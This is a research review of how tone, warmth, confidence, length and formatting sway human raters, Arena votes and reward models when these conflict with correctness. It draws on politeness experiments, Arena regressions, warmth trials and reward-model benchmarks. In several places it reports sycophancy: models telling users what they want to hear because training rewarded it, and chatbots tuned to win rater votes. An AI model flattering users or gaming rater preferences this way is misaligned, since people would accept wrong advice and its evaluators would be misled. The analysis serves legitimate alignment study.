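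The full model explained 97% of the variance in people's choices. A version without the kindness goal explained 96%, so the close fit is weak evidence for that goal on its own. But a comparison that penalised models for flexibility favoured the full model by a factor of at least 50,000, and only the full model reproduced people's strong preference for "not terrible" and "not bad" when the performance was bad.

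According to the model, a speaker who wants to look informative should be more negative than one who is just being informative. Speakers can therefore also be blunt for show, and a listener who always takes bluntness as proof of honesty can be exploited.

The experiment tested what speakers choose to say, so it supports the model's account of listeners only indirectly. The model also has no manipulative speaker, so its listener can conclude that someone was just being nice, but not that they were trying to sell something.

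### Language models as speakers and as judges of motive

Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, gave the poem task to 11 language models, the newest from 2024. The models' choices correlated with people's at .75 for GPT-4o and .73 for the best open model, but at only .41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and .11 for the smallest model. Even the better models tended to choose one answer where people's answers varied. When told only to be informative about a poor performance, models sometimes still softened the verdict where people would say it "was bad".

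Zhao and Hawkins then let 156 people and three of the models answer in their own words. Another 156 people compared the answers and preferred the model's in 66% of trials. The preference was strongest, at 72%, when the goal was to be informative. By 2024 these models could evidently use politeness well, but making a tactful remark is a different skill from working out why someone else made one.

Psychologists use "vigilance" to mean keeping track of other people's reliability and motives. *Under the Influence* (2026) gives the example that people find scientific research less credible when they learn that a private company or donor paid for it. *Beyond Skepticism* (2026) suggests that several known failures of language models reflect a lack of vigilance, including following ill-intentioned instructions and agreeing with whatever the user believes. But the second failure could also occur in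 a model that recognises exactly what a user wants to hear and says it because training rewarded it for doing so.

Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, directly tested how models infer motives. In their scenario, a doctor finds out that another doctor has been charging an insurance company for treatment that patients never received. The first doctor then either reports the fraud or says nothing. Gemma 4 12B and four Claude models rated the first doctor's motives on a six-point scale. When that doctor reported the fraud, the models rated concern for others 0.59 to 1.59 points higher than people did, and the wish to harm the colleague 0.08 to 1.71 points lower.

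Free answers about a similar case, in which an employee discovers that colleagues have misled customers, showed the same difference. Between 8.5% and 16.3% of people's answers mentioned a wish to harm, get back at or embarrass the colleagues, compared with at most 1% of Gemma's. After Wu and Shi added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, Gemma mentioned such a motive in 55% to 93% of its answers. An irrelevant sentence about moving an armchair raised the figure to 7% at most.

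Gemma therefore behaved like an observer who thinks malice is rare but will believe in it given a reason. In the shop, a nurse who thought only 1% of assistants were manipulative, and split the rest between well-meaning and blunt as before, would still put the chance of good intent at 85% after a warm, harmful answer. This doesn't make the models wrong, since people can also misjudge whistleblowers. But an openly stated grudge is a much clearer clue than a kind tone beside harmful advice, and Wu and Shi didn't test whether models detect the less obvious clue.

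The researchers tested whether Gemma internally represented more suspicion of the doctor than its ratings showed. They trained linear probes, which are simple formulas that estimate from a model's internal activity how strongly it represents something, and compared the estimates with Gemma's ratings. The two roughly agreed for self-interest and malice, so the ratings didn't seem to omit a harsher internal view. For duty and concern for others, Gemma's ratings of the doctor were well above the probes' estimates.

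## How human raters of AI replies weight tone

Participants in the experiments on traits and motives judged other people, whereas someone rating a chatbot judges a reply, often to a question they asked because they didn't know the answer. Much of the public evidence about what these raters prefer comes from Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena, where visitors type a request, read replies from two anonymous models and vote for one. By 22 November, Arena (2026) had collected more than 9.2 million votes on 427 models for its text leaderboard.

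### Tone in Arena votes

Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, but estimates a strength for each model instead of a score for each reply. In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the calculation:

log odds that the left reply wins = β_left − β_right + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …

The βs are the strengths of the two models. Each *z* is how much the two replies differ in one feature of style, and its γ is how much that feature helps a reply win. For length, *z* is the difference in length divided by the combined length. Twenty extra tokens (words or pieces of words) therefore count for much more between replies of 20 and 40 tokens, where *z* is .33, than between replies of 500 and 520, where it is .02. The other features were counts of headings, lists and bold text, which all had much smaller effects than length.

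In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emojis and tone to the regression. They had a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, sort the chatbots' replies by tone into five classes, from "very negative" (angry or sarcastic, for example) to "very positive" (extremely enthusiastic or very cheerful). They told it to ignore the user's messages and how cheerful or gloomy the subject was. They then fitted the regression twice, once with all the features and once with only tone and emojis.

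| Feature | Coefficient, all features | Coefficient, tone and emojis only |
|---|---|---|
| Length | .238 | |
| Very positive | .029 | .042 |
| Positive | .015 | .026 |
| Neutral | −.026 | −.046 |
| Negative | −.043 | −.052 |
| Very negative | −.003 | .001 |
| Emojis | −.004 | −.005 |

Each reply has exactly one class of tone, so the gaps between the classes' coefficients are more informative than the coefficients alone. With all features included, the gap between very positive and neutral is .054, less than a quarter of the coefficient for length. Without length and formatting, the gap grows to .088. More than a third of enthusiasm's apparent advantage therefore came from enthusiastic replies being longer or formatted differently.

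The raw results suggest a much larger effect. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time, but those percentages don't adjust for length or for which models wrote the replies. If we add the .054 gap directly to the log odds, a very positive reply would beat a neutral one of the same length, from an equally strong model, only about 51% of the time. This conversion is rough because it depends on how Chen and colleagues scaled the features, but most of the raw advantage seems to come from something other than tone.

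Oddly, very negative replies beat negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that this reflects requests such as "Roast me", where users reward the chatbot that insults them with conviction. A half-hearted roast is a worse answer to that request, so some of these votes are for substance. There may also be few such votes, since the published win rate for very negative replies against positive ones, 0.402597, equals 31/77 to six decimal places and could rest on fewer than a hundred votes.

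### Why the votes can't settle the question

Nobody assigned tone at random, so enthusiastic replies may also have been better. Chen and colleagues noticed that newer models on Arena seemed more expressive than older ones, and newer models also tend to be more capable. The regression controls for the models' average strength, but a single model's tone can still vary with the quality of its answers. For example, its replies might be cheerful when they give a good recipe and subdued when they explain that it can't help.

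The tone classes may also partly reflect substance. The "negative" class covers replies that are "mildly critical", so it could easily include a reply that points out a real flaw in someone's business plan. That reply may then lose votes because of the bad news rather than its tone.

In an independent study, *chatbot arena analysis*, Liu (2026) used about 98,000 votes from 2025 to predict the winner from 11 features of the text. The coefficient for word count was .58 overall but only .14 when the two models had similar win rates, which suggests that much of the apparent preference for long replies was a preference for the stronger models that wrote them. Liu also included a sycophancy score, which didn't predict the winner (*p* = .72). Flattery may not affect votes the way cheerfulness does, although a score built from simple text features could miss most flattery.

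Neither analysis measured whether the replies were correct, so even a perfect estimate of tone's effect wouldn't show how much weight raters give tone relative to substance.

### What Arena corrects for now

Chen and colleagues planned to add tone to all the leaderboard's categories, but Arena doesn't appear to have made it part of the standard correction. The style data in LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, from summer 2025, consist of token and formatting counts. Arena says in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) that it has logged every change to its method since July 2025, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) has no entry through late October 2026 that adds tone.

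Arena does add corrections when it finds a bias. In May 2026 it began correcting for two biases in votes collected during ordinary chats. These votes favored the reply on the left and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns. Arena's *FAQ* still describes style control as part of its method, and Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards with and without style control. The rival leaderboard in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) corrects for length, formatting and loading time. It doesn't correct for tone either, though Scale AI lists tone among the things that can influence users' choices.

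Small effects matter at the top of a leaderboard. On 22 November 2026, Arena's leading text model was seven points ahead of the next. The 2025 estimate of .054 in log odds is worth about nine points on the usual scale for such ratings, where 400 points means ten-to-one odds. If that estimate still held, a model could gain more than the seven-point lead by writing very positive replies instead of neutral ones.

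Developers have a reason to tune their models' tone. The experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was one of the models that fell in the rankings when Chen and colleagues controlled for tone. Arena said in a statement, quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

### Varying warmth and correctness separately

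Li and colleagues recommended randomized trials of style in 2024, because assigning tone at random can break its link with quality. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne ran such a trial in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), varying the warmth and correctness of a chatbot's answers. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals first showed that they recognise themselves in a mirror. The chatbot's answer appeared beside each question, and three of the six answers each person saw were wrong.

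Half of the design concerned tone. A neutral chatbot first produced a correct and an incorrect answer to every question. A warm chatbot then rewrote each answer with emojis and emotional language, opening with "Amazing question!" and closing with an offer to explore the topic further. Each participant saw only warm answers or only neutral ones. Participants earned £0.10 per question answered and could look things up, while a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

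Yazan and colleagues measured reliance by recording whether participants were right and whether they chose the same answer as the chatbot. They measured checking by counting follow-up messages, visits to other AI tools and visits to ordinary websites.

| Chatbot's answer | Effect of warmth on agreement (log odds) | Standard error | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 0.72 | 0.33 | .030 |
| Correct | 0.66 | 0.35 | .057 |
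| All answers together | 0.47 | 0.27 | .077 |

An increase of 0.72 in log odds means that the odds of accepting a wrong answer roughly doubled when it was warm. The increase for correct answers was almost the same, at 0.66, but Yazan and colleagues emphasise the result for wrong answers because it was statistically significant and the other narrowly missed significance. They didn't fit an interaction term to test whether the effect of warmth depended on correctness, and these figures give little reason to think it did.

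The results fit a judge with fixed weights, but they also fit many other rules. If we treat the two estimates as independent, the difference between them could be anywhere from about −0.9 to 1.0, so the experiment could have missed substantial discounting of warmth in wrong answers. Participants who didn't realise an answer was wrong would have had no reason to discount its warmth.

Correctness had a larger effect than warmth, raising the log odds of agreement by 1.12 compared with 0.47 in the analysis of all the answers. Both numbers depend on how strong the researchers made each cue, so they don't give a general trade-off rate. The warm chatbot scored 5.66 out of 7 for warmth and the "neutral" one 4.78, so participants found even the neutral one fairly friendly. A curt chatbot might have produced a bigger difference. The errors were also subtle, since the researchers had picked the most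 common misleading answer from search results.

Warmth had no significant effect on whether participants got the questions right. This doesn't rule out an effect on whether they accepted the chatbot's wrong answers, since someone who rejected one could still pick one of two other wrong options. Warmth also had no significant effect on any of the three measures of checking, so there is no sign that it influenced participants by discouraging them from looking things up. Only seven participants mentioned warmth when asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, and four of those saw it as a bad sign, so any influence it had probably went unnoticed.

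Many experiments on agreeable chatbots change more than tone. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), the "soft-sycophantic" chatbot was instructed to avoid blunt correction and to revise its position towards the user's after any pushback. The second instruction changes the substance of its replies, so users' reactions to such a chatbot can't show how much they value gentleness.

### When tone changes what raters believe

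Early evidence on human feedback concerned confidence rather than warmth. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) had annotators rate generated replies that varied in assertiveness and complexity. Annotators preferred the more assertive replies, and assertiveness also distorted their judgments of which errors the replies contained. They gave too little weight to factual errors and inconsistency in their overall preference scores.

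This suggests that tone can influence raters in two ways. A rater may simply enjoy a confident reply, or may believe that its claims are more likely to be true. In the second case, the rater's estimate of substance is *S* + *cT*, where *c* is how much tone inflates it, and the reply's score becomes (*a* + *bc*)*T* + *bS*. A count of preferences measures only the combined weight on tone, *a* + *bc*. Asking raters to ignore style and judge accuracy might remove *a* but would not change *c*.

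Yazan's experiment provides evidence that warmth can act through the second route. Participants were trying to find the correct answer, so enjoying an enthusiastic reply was no reason to accept it. Yazan and colleagues also describe a 2025 experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more, even though its guidance was worse. Other results are mixed. Yazan and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a chatbot's warmth didn't make people more willing to accept it.

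People also respond to substance. *But it sounded confident* describes a study of medical advice from chatbots in which inaccurate advice lowered trust ratings by about two points, a large drop. So ordinary readers can notice at least some errors. Whether tone can hide an error probably depends on how hard the error is to spot.

### Which raters rely on tone most

Experts may care less about tone than lay people do because they can judge the substance for themselves, but researchers don't seem to have tested this by giving both groups the same pairs of replies in which tone and substance conflict. In 2023, Ayers and colleagues asked health professionals to compare physicians' and a chatbot's replies to patients' questions on a public forum. The professionals rated the chatbot's replies higher for both quality and empathy. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* reports the same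 pattern among lay readers, who also gave the chatbot higher ratings for trust.

Both groups therefore liked the friendlier source, the chatbot, but its replies also contained more biomedical information, along with more validation and praise for seeking help. Readers also rated replies as more empathic when they thought a physician had written them, whoever the real author was.

Patients can be demanding about substance. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, a panel of patients rated chatbot and physician replies to messages from people with cancer. When the messages asked for general information, the panel trusted the chatbot's replies about as much as the physicians'. When the messages concerned medical decisions, the panel rated the chatbot's replies slightly trustworthy or not trustworthy at all 49% of the time, compared with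 7% for the physicians' replies. The panel also found the chatbot's replies to these messages much less complete, and the incompleteness may have been easier to notice than a false claim.

In Yazan's experiment, people who felt familiar with a question's topic were more likely to accept the chatbot's wrong answer, as were people who trusted chatbots more. Those who knew more about AI and chatbots were better at finding the right answer when the chatbot was wrong, although they didn't check significantly more often. The researchers didn't test whether the effect of warmth differed between these groups, so the results don't show who was most influenced by it.

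The same gap exists for hurried and careful raters. A rushed rater has less time to examine claims, and tone is quick to notice, so haste would plausibly give tone more weight. But Yazan and colleagues excluded anyone who finished in under five minutes and always chose the chatbot's answer, which is sensible for data quality but removes the people most likely to show the effect. In September 2025, Arena likewise began filtering out voters with statistically anomalous patterns.

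All 199 people in Yazan's experiment could search the web, but 63 never opened an ordinary website, while 82 opened one for all six questions. Visiting more websites didn't predict better answers, probably in part because the wrong answers came from misleading search results. To learn whether checking facts reduces how much weight raters give to tone, researchers would need to give reliable reference material to some raters but not others.

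### When relying on tone is reasonable

Raters who favor warmth may just be reporting what they want. In *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health* (2026), a survey of Australians, respondents found one medical summary much more empathic than another, mainly because of its tone and wording rather than its clinical content. The researchers argue that patients can find an accurate, complete summary cold or alienating, so evaluations should cover more than correctness and safety. They also warn developers not to use empathy to hide inaccuracy.

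If patients absorb advice more easily when it is kind, removing every effect of tone from a leaderboard would discard something useful. This is a reason to give warmth some weight, but it gives little guidance on how much.

Raters may also use warmth to estimate substance they can't judge directly. Suppose tone and substance are normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1, and correlate at ρ. The rater sees the tone clearly but reads the substance with a random error whose variance is *v*. A rater who cares only about substance should then weight tone relative to their own reading of the substance by

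*a*/*b* = ρ*v*/(1 − ρ²).

Suppose ρ is .3. A pharmacist comparing the replies about ibuprofen and warfarin might have a *v* of .1, which gives a ratio of .03, so the pharmacist should give tone almost no weight. A patient who has never heard of the interaction might have a *v* of 4. That gives a ratio of 1.3, so the patient should rely on tone more than on their own impression of the medical claims. Both want only good advice. Weighting tone this heavily gives the patient the best guesses across all the replies, but it may still lead them to favor reply A.

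The best weight on tone depends on ρ. If warmth is unrelated to accuracy, ρ is zero and so is the best weight, for the patient as well as the pharmacist, however little the patient knows. Yazan's experiment made ρ zero by including a warm version of every answer, correct or incorrect. Participants could not have known this, and may have relied on tone out of a habit that works elsewhere. It is doubtful that the habit works with real chatbots, because training on human ratings can make a model warmer without making it more accurate.

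The two defences predict different responses to better information. If the patient reads the NHS guidance before choosing, *v* falls. A patient who used warmth only as a clue should then rely on it much less, but one who values warmth for its own sake should still give it credit, even if they now choose reply B.

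## How reward models learn to weight tone, and what they do when it conflicts with substance

A reward model learns which replies raters chose but not why. One rater may pick a warm reply because warmth is pleasant, and another because warm writers seem better informed, but both choices give the model the same label. How much weight the model gives tone depends on which replies raters chose, what else those replies had in common, and how well the model can tell good advice from bad.

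### The trade-off rate

A reward model's scores may behave roughly as if they followed the rule *aT* + *bS*, where *a* is the weight on tone, *b* is the weight on substance and *a*/*b* is the trade-off rate. This is only an approximation, because no reward model stores one number for tone and another for substance.

Suppose *a*, the weight on tone, is 0.5 and *b*, the weight on substance, is 1, so the rate is 0.5. Reply B is one unit better than reply A in substance and three units worse in tone. It gains 1 point for substance and loses 1.5 for tone, so it scores 0.5 lower than reply A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it wins 1/(1 + e^0.5), or 38%, of comparisons. Reply A, the harmful one, usually wins even though substance has twice the weight of tone, because the gap in tone is three times the gap in substance. If the gap in tone were only one unit, reply B would win 62% of the time.

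Doubling both weights leaves the trade-off rate at 0.5 but lowers reply B's share from 38% to 27%. For a given pair, the rate determines which reply scores higher, and the size of the weights determines by how much. Most benchmarks record only which reply scored higher, so they provide evidence about the rate but not the size of the weights.

### Why ordinary comparisons leave the rate uncertain

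If the reply with better substance usually has the better tone too, most comparisons reveal little about the rate at which raters trade one for the other. Consider a hypothetical set of 100 pairs in which the replies always differ by one unit of tone and one unit of substance. In 90 of them, one reply is better on both, and raters choose it 81 times. The other ten are conflict pairs, where one reply has better tone and the other has better substance, and raters choose the one with better substance six times.

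The best-fitting weights follow from two equations. In the 90 pairs, the log odds of choosing the leading reply are *a* + *b* = ln(81/9) = 2.20. In the conflict pairs, the log odds of choosing the reply with better substance are *b* − *a* = ln(6/4) = 0.41. The table shows the solution, and what it would have been if raters had chosen the reply with better substance two more or two fewer times in the conflict pairs.

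| Conflict pairs in which raters chose better substance | *a* | *b* | Trade-off rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 10 | 1.30 | 0.90 | 1.45 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.90 | 1.30 | 0.69 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.41 | 1.79 | 0.23 |

Changing two of the raters' hundred choices can double the rate or cut it to a third. A test on similar pairs would barely reveal the difference. In the middle case, a model that used only substance would match the raters' choices on 87 of the 100 pairs, compared with 85 for a model that used only tone.

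Developers use far more than 100 pairs, so chance matters less to them. But more data doesn't help a model that can't tell which reply is correct. The formula for how heavily an uninformed rater should weight tone, *a*/*b* = ρ*v*/(1 − ρ²), also applies to reward models, with *v* as the variance of the error in the model's reading of substance and *b* as the weight on that reading. Even if all the raters were experts who ignored tone, a model trained to predict their choices would put weight on it. If tone and substance correlate at .5, a model with a *v* of 1 would predict the experts' choices best with a trade-off rate of 0.67, and a weaker model with a *v* of 4 would do best with a rate of 2.7.

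Training can add to the problem because each pair influences the model less as the model gets better at predicting it. A pair's influence on the scores is 1 minus the probability the model already gives the chosen reply, so it is 0.5 when the replies are tied and about 0.05 when the chosen reply leads by three points. A few words often reveal a reply's tone, while checking its claims takes knowledge. If the model learns tone first, the chosen reply soon leads by a wide margin in most pairs, and those pairs then do little to teach the model whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin. Pairs in which tone and substance conflict continue to influence it, but there are few of them.

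### Skews in preference data

The best evidence on how preference data produce these weights concerns length and formatting. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier work showing that people chose the longer reply in 56% to 63% of comparisons in open datasets. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a public collection used to train many open reward models. A reply formatted as a list was preferred 65.5% of the time when the other reply was not, and a reply containing jargon was preferred 54.4% of the time when the other had none.

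A reward model can turn a small imbalance like this into a much larger one. A 54.4% win rate corresponds to a weight of only ln(54.4/45.6), or 0.18. But if two replies differ only in jargon, that weight gives the one with more jargon the higher score every time, rather than 54.4% of the time as in the data.

Bharadwaj and colleagues came close to this with rewritten pairs that isolated one feature at a time. For jargon, the reward models' choices differed from those of the majority of human judges more than half the time. Across all five features, the choices of reward models and language-model judges differed from the majority's in 39.4% of comparisons. A strong reward model tended to choose responses with the exaggerated features (average correlation +.36), while people tended slightly to reject them (−.12).

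People also liked jargon less in the rewritten pairs than the training data suggested. Bharadwaj and colleagues think this may be partly because features stand out more in isolation. Another possibility is that technical words in ordinary replies often come with more expert content, and the reward models learned to score the words highly.

Flattery is the only one of the five features that comes close to tone, and the evidence that reward models overvalue it is weak. They chose the flattering reply about as often as people did, roughly half the time. But they disagreed with people about which reply was better in 40.6% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random choices, so they were poor at predicting when people would prefer flattery.

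A small share of biased examples can be enough to bias a reward model. In *From Lists to Emojis* (2025), Zhang, Xiong and colleagues gave a reward model a significant format bias by making less than 1% of its training data biased. This is plausible if the rest of the data contains little evidence about that format, because a few consistent pairs can then determine how much weight the model gives it.

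Label quality also depends on whether raters can check what they read. In an experiment in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the same annotators labelled three comparable sets of pairs, which the researchers used to improve a reward model with an average benchmark score of 71.0.

| What annotators had | Reward model's average score afterwards |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two replies | 71.4 |
| Also notes on the task and what a good reply needs | 72.1 |
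| The full procedure, including search engines and strong language models | 74.2 |

The largest gain came when annotators could look things up. The score averages several benchmarks, so it doesn't show that the reward model gave less weight to tone. But the gain is consistent with the idea that raters provide better evidence about substance when they can check it.

### What reward models remember

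A reward model can also get conflict pairs right during training by memorising them. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) studied when this happens in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, using two collections of human choices, PRISM (about 58,000 pairs) and Community Alignment (about 137,000). They trained a small reward model 25 times on each collection, leaving out different users each time, so that every pair was in the training data for 20 runs and absent from the other five. This let them compare the probability the model assigned to the person's choice when it had trained on the pair and when it hadn't.

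The model did well on unseen pairs when people had chosen the longer, more complex reply, but when they had chosen the shorter, simpler one, it tended to predict their choice correctly only after training on that pair. High accuracy on the training data can therefore hide a strong preference for length that affects how the model scores new replies.

Politeness had a similar but smaller effect in Community Alignment. The model predicted people's choices better when they had chosen the more polite reply, especially on unseen pairs, which suggests that it leaned towards politeness. Differences in politeness affected its predictions on unseen pairs about a third as much as differences in length and complexity did, and about a seventh as much in PRISM.

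Apologies seemed to count against a reply in PRISM. On unseen pairs, the reward model predicted people's choices less accurately when they had chosen the reply with the more apologetic opening. This may have little to do with sympathy ("I'm so sorry, that sounds miserable"), because chatbots often apologise when they refuse a request ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that"), and the model also did badly when people had preferred a refusal.

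The datasets contained very little evidence about the kind of warmth in reply A. Fewer than 1% of the pairs in each dataset had one reply that acknowledged the user's emotional state and one that didn't. A reward model trained on them would have to learn how much weight to give such sympathy mostly from other kinds of pleasant language.

These findings are associations and depend on software that classified the tone of each reply. The reward model had only about one billion parameters, but Verhoeven and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a model three times the size.

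### Conflicts over length and formatting

*RM-BENCH* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of whether reward models can recognise a correct reply when a wrong one looks more impressive. It varies length and formatting, not tone. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 points to a short, correct explanation of Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the explanation wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding seven words to the end of the wrong version raised its score to 4.66.

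For each question in the benchmark, GPT-4o or another language model wrote one correct and one incorrect reply. In the safety questions, "correct" means refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one. GPT-4o then produced three versions of each reply: a short one, a long one in plain text and a long one with headings, lists or other formatting. Pairing each correct version with each incorrect one gives nine comparisons per question.

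| | Wrong reply is short | Wrong reply is long and plain | Wrong reply is long and formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct reply is short** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct reply is long and plain** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct reply is long and formatted** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In the hard comparisons, the wrong reply has the more elaborate style, so length and formatting conflict with correctness. The leading reward model in 2024 chose the correct reply in only 46.6% of these comparisons, slightly worse than guessing.

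That figure is now well out of date. THU-KEG's *RM-Bench* project page later added a result of 80.24% for DeepSeek-R1, a language-model judge rather than a trained reward model. The highest figure for a reward model appears to be the 93.5% that *Skywork-Reward-V2* reported in July 2025. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues still described the Skywork-Reward-V2 series as the state of the art in resisting these biases.

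The last column of this table gives a rough estimate of how much a more elaborate style counts compared with being correct.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Effect of style ÷ effect of correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward 8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 0.99 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | −0.35 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% | 0.76 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 0.24 |
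| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, larger training set | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 0.12 |

The estimate assumes that a correct reply's lead over an incorrect one follows a normal distribution across pairs, and that a more elaborate style shifts that lead by a fixed amount. Accuracy on comparisons of normal difficulty gives the average lead, and the accuracy gap between easy and hard comparisons gives the effect of style. For the 2024 leader, the average lead was 0.67 standard deviations and the effect of style was 0.66, so a more elaborate style in the incorrect reply cancelled almost all of the advantage of being correct. For the best model in the table, the figures were 1.87 and 0.23.

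Most of the improvement between those two models therefore seems to have come from recognising errors better. If the average lead had risen to 1.87 while the effect of style stayed at 0.66, accuracy on the hard comparisons would have been about 89%. If the effect of style had fallen to 0.23 while the lead stayed at 0.67, accuracy would have been about 67%. A reward model that scores well on the hard comparisons may therefore still be influenced by style, but recognise errors well enough to outweigh that influence.

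Accuracy also varies by subject, for the same reason. On the hard comparisons, the 2024 leader was right only 28.4% of the time in mathematics and 30.7% in computer code, where one wrong step can spoil a plausible answer. Liu and colleagues also tested a reward model that scores correctness and verbosity separately. Its correctness scores clearly separated good replies from bad ones only on safety questions, where one reply refuses and the other doesn't. A separate correctness score therefore doesn't help much if the model can't judge correctness.

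The problem also persists in older data, despite better reward models. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on an unmodified earlier version of the Skywork collection, and it was right in 42.4% of the hard comparisons.

In this benchmark, the short correct replies to general questions average 40 tokens and the long plain ones 351, so the extra length can add useful detail as well as change the style. That is some reason for a reward model to score the long replies higher, though not when they are wrong.

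SOLAR did better on the hard comparisons than on the easy ones, which suggests that it penalised elaborate replies. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that some newer reward models do this too. They tested five reward models on primary-school maths problems, using correct answers of about 171 words, wrong answers of about 184 and padded correct answers of about 477. The oldest model, based on the language model DeBERTa, chose the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several of the newer models chose it less often when it was padded, and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer.

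Three of the newer models, all from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, were 10.5 to 35.5 percentage points more accurate on RM-Bench when the correct reply had the more elaborate style than when the wrong one did. The padded maths answers added words without adding much information, which may explain why the two tests gave different results. A single weight on length evidently can't describe how these models behave in both tests, and the same could be true of tone.

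### Conflicts over confidence

Fein and colleagues also tested hedging, which is closer to tone than length is, though it also tells the reader how likely the answer is to be right. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers and left others direct. They argued that a reward model that knows the subject should rank the four kinds of answer in this order:

1. correct and direct
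2. correct and hedged
3. wrong and hedged
4. wrong and direct.

All five models preferred wrong answers without a hedge, even though a hedge should improve a wrong answer by warning the reader. A needless hedge should lower a correct answer's score somewhat, but not below a wrong answer's. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy in choosing it over wrong answers fell by an average of 22.6%.

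In the warfarin example, a reward model making this error would prefer "ibuprofen is fine" to "I'm not entirely sure, but I think you should avoid ibuprofen", even though a patient would be safer acting on the hedged reply. If raters favour assertive replies, as earlier research on human feedback found, a reward model could learn this preference from them. It could also learn the preference from replies in which confident writers were right more often.

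The 8B Skywork-Reward-V2 model was among the five, although it had chosen the correct reply in 86.5% of RM-Bench's hard comparisons. A reward model that resists being swayed by length and formatting can evidently still misjudge uncertainty. The two tests use different questions, so comparing their percentages can't show which feature the model weights more.

### Positive and warm language

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing tone itself. The researchers compared a reward model before and after training on 160,800 pairs of replies, in which people had chosen the more helpful or harmless reply. They had a language model label each text for 19 features, then used regression to estimate how much each feature contributed to the reward model's score.

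The model learned to give more weight to substance during training, but it still rewarded style and tone. After training, a harmless text scored 2.09 points higher than a harmful one with otherwise the same features, on a scale from about −8.5 to 6.2. Before training, the harmless text had scored 0.85 points lower. Eloquence added 0.81 points after training, and positive sentiment was also among the features that raised scores most.

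In 26% of the pairs, the model also gave the higher score to the text that people had rejected. This was more likely when the rejected text was positive or eloquent. When Revel and colleagues rewrote texts to sound more positive, the model often disagreed with people's choices even more. The rewrites are better evidence than the regression because they change the tone deliberately instead of relying on differences the texts already had.

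But some of the reward model's apparent errors may be doubtful labels. The researchers had a separate language model compare the texts for helpfulness and harmlessness. It agreed with the raters on 86% of the pairs that the reward model got right both before and after training, but on only 34% of the pairs that the reward model got wrong both times. The study therefore can't show how often positive language made the reward model favour a false or harmful reply.

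The reward model was also small (435 million parameters) and used the same DeBERTa base as the oldest model in Fein's study. That model reacted to length in the opposite way to several newer ones, so it is risky to assume that newer models react to positive language as it did.

*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested warmth in more recent models, but here the substance was how well a reply fit a particular user's values. The study tested whether reward models can choose the reply that suits that user, for example when the user asks whether family is important. The researchers wrote replies with opposing positions on 24 such topics and varied four aspects of style: length, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth. They then gave two trained reward models and four language-model judges a profile of the user's values and preferred style.

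The best models chose the right reply less than 75% of the time when given a person's full profile, but accuracy exceeded 99% with only the relevant parts. The second figure is high partly because the researchers kept only conversations in which a strong model made no mistakes when it had just the relevant information. Still, the gap shows that models had trouble finding what mattered in a long profile.

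When one reply matched the user's values and the other matched the user's preferred style, the models tended to choose the one that matched the style. This is evidence that style can outweigh content, but it differs from choosing reply A over reply B in two ways. The users had said which style they wanted, so choosing it partly meant following their instructions. The content also concerned values, such as how important family is, and a reply that doesn't share the user's view isn't necessarily wrong or dangerous.

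That result also combines all four styles, so it doesn't show how much warmth contributed. When given no information about the user, the models favoured long and confident replies, and Ghate and colleagues don't list warmth among the models' strong preferences. Researchers don't yet seem to have measured how large a factual error a warmer tone can offset in a reward model's score. Measuring this would require replies that vary in both warmth and the size of the error.

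### Dialect

Reward models can also penalise dialect. In *Rejected Dialects* (2025), Mire, Aysola and colleagues compared how reward models treated texts in African American Language and in White Mainstream English. The models often scored the African American Language texts lower, and were about 4% less accurate on average at predicting people's preferences between such texts.

The lower scores suggest that the models penalize the dialect itself. The lower accuracy suggests that they are also worse at judging the substance of replies written in it. If so, the calculation for a model that judges substance poorly applies here too, and the models have more reason to rely on surface features when they score these replies. Removing the dialect penalty would not improve their judgment of substance.

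## Language-model judges: recognising a cue and using it

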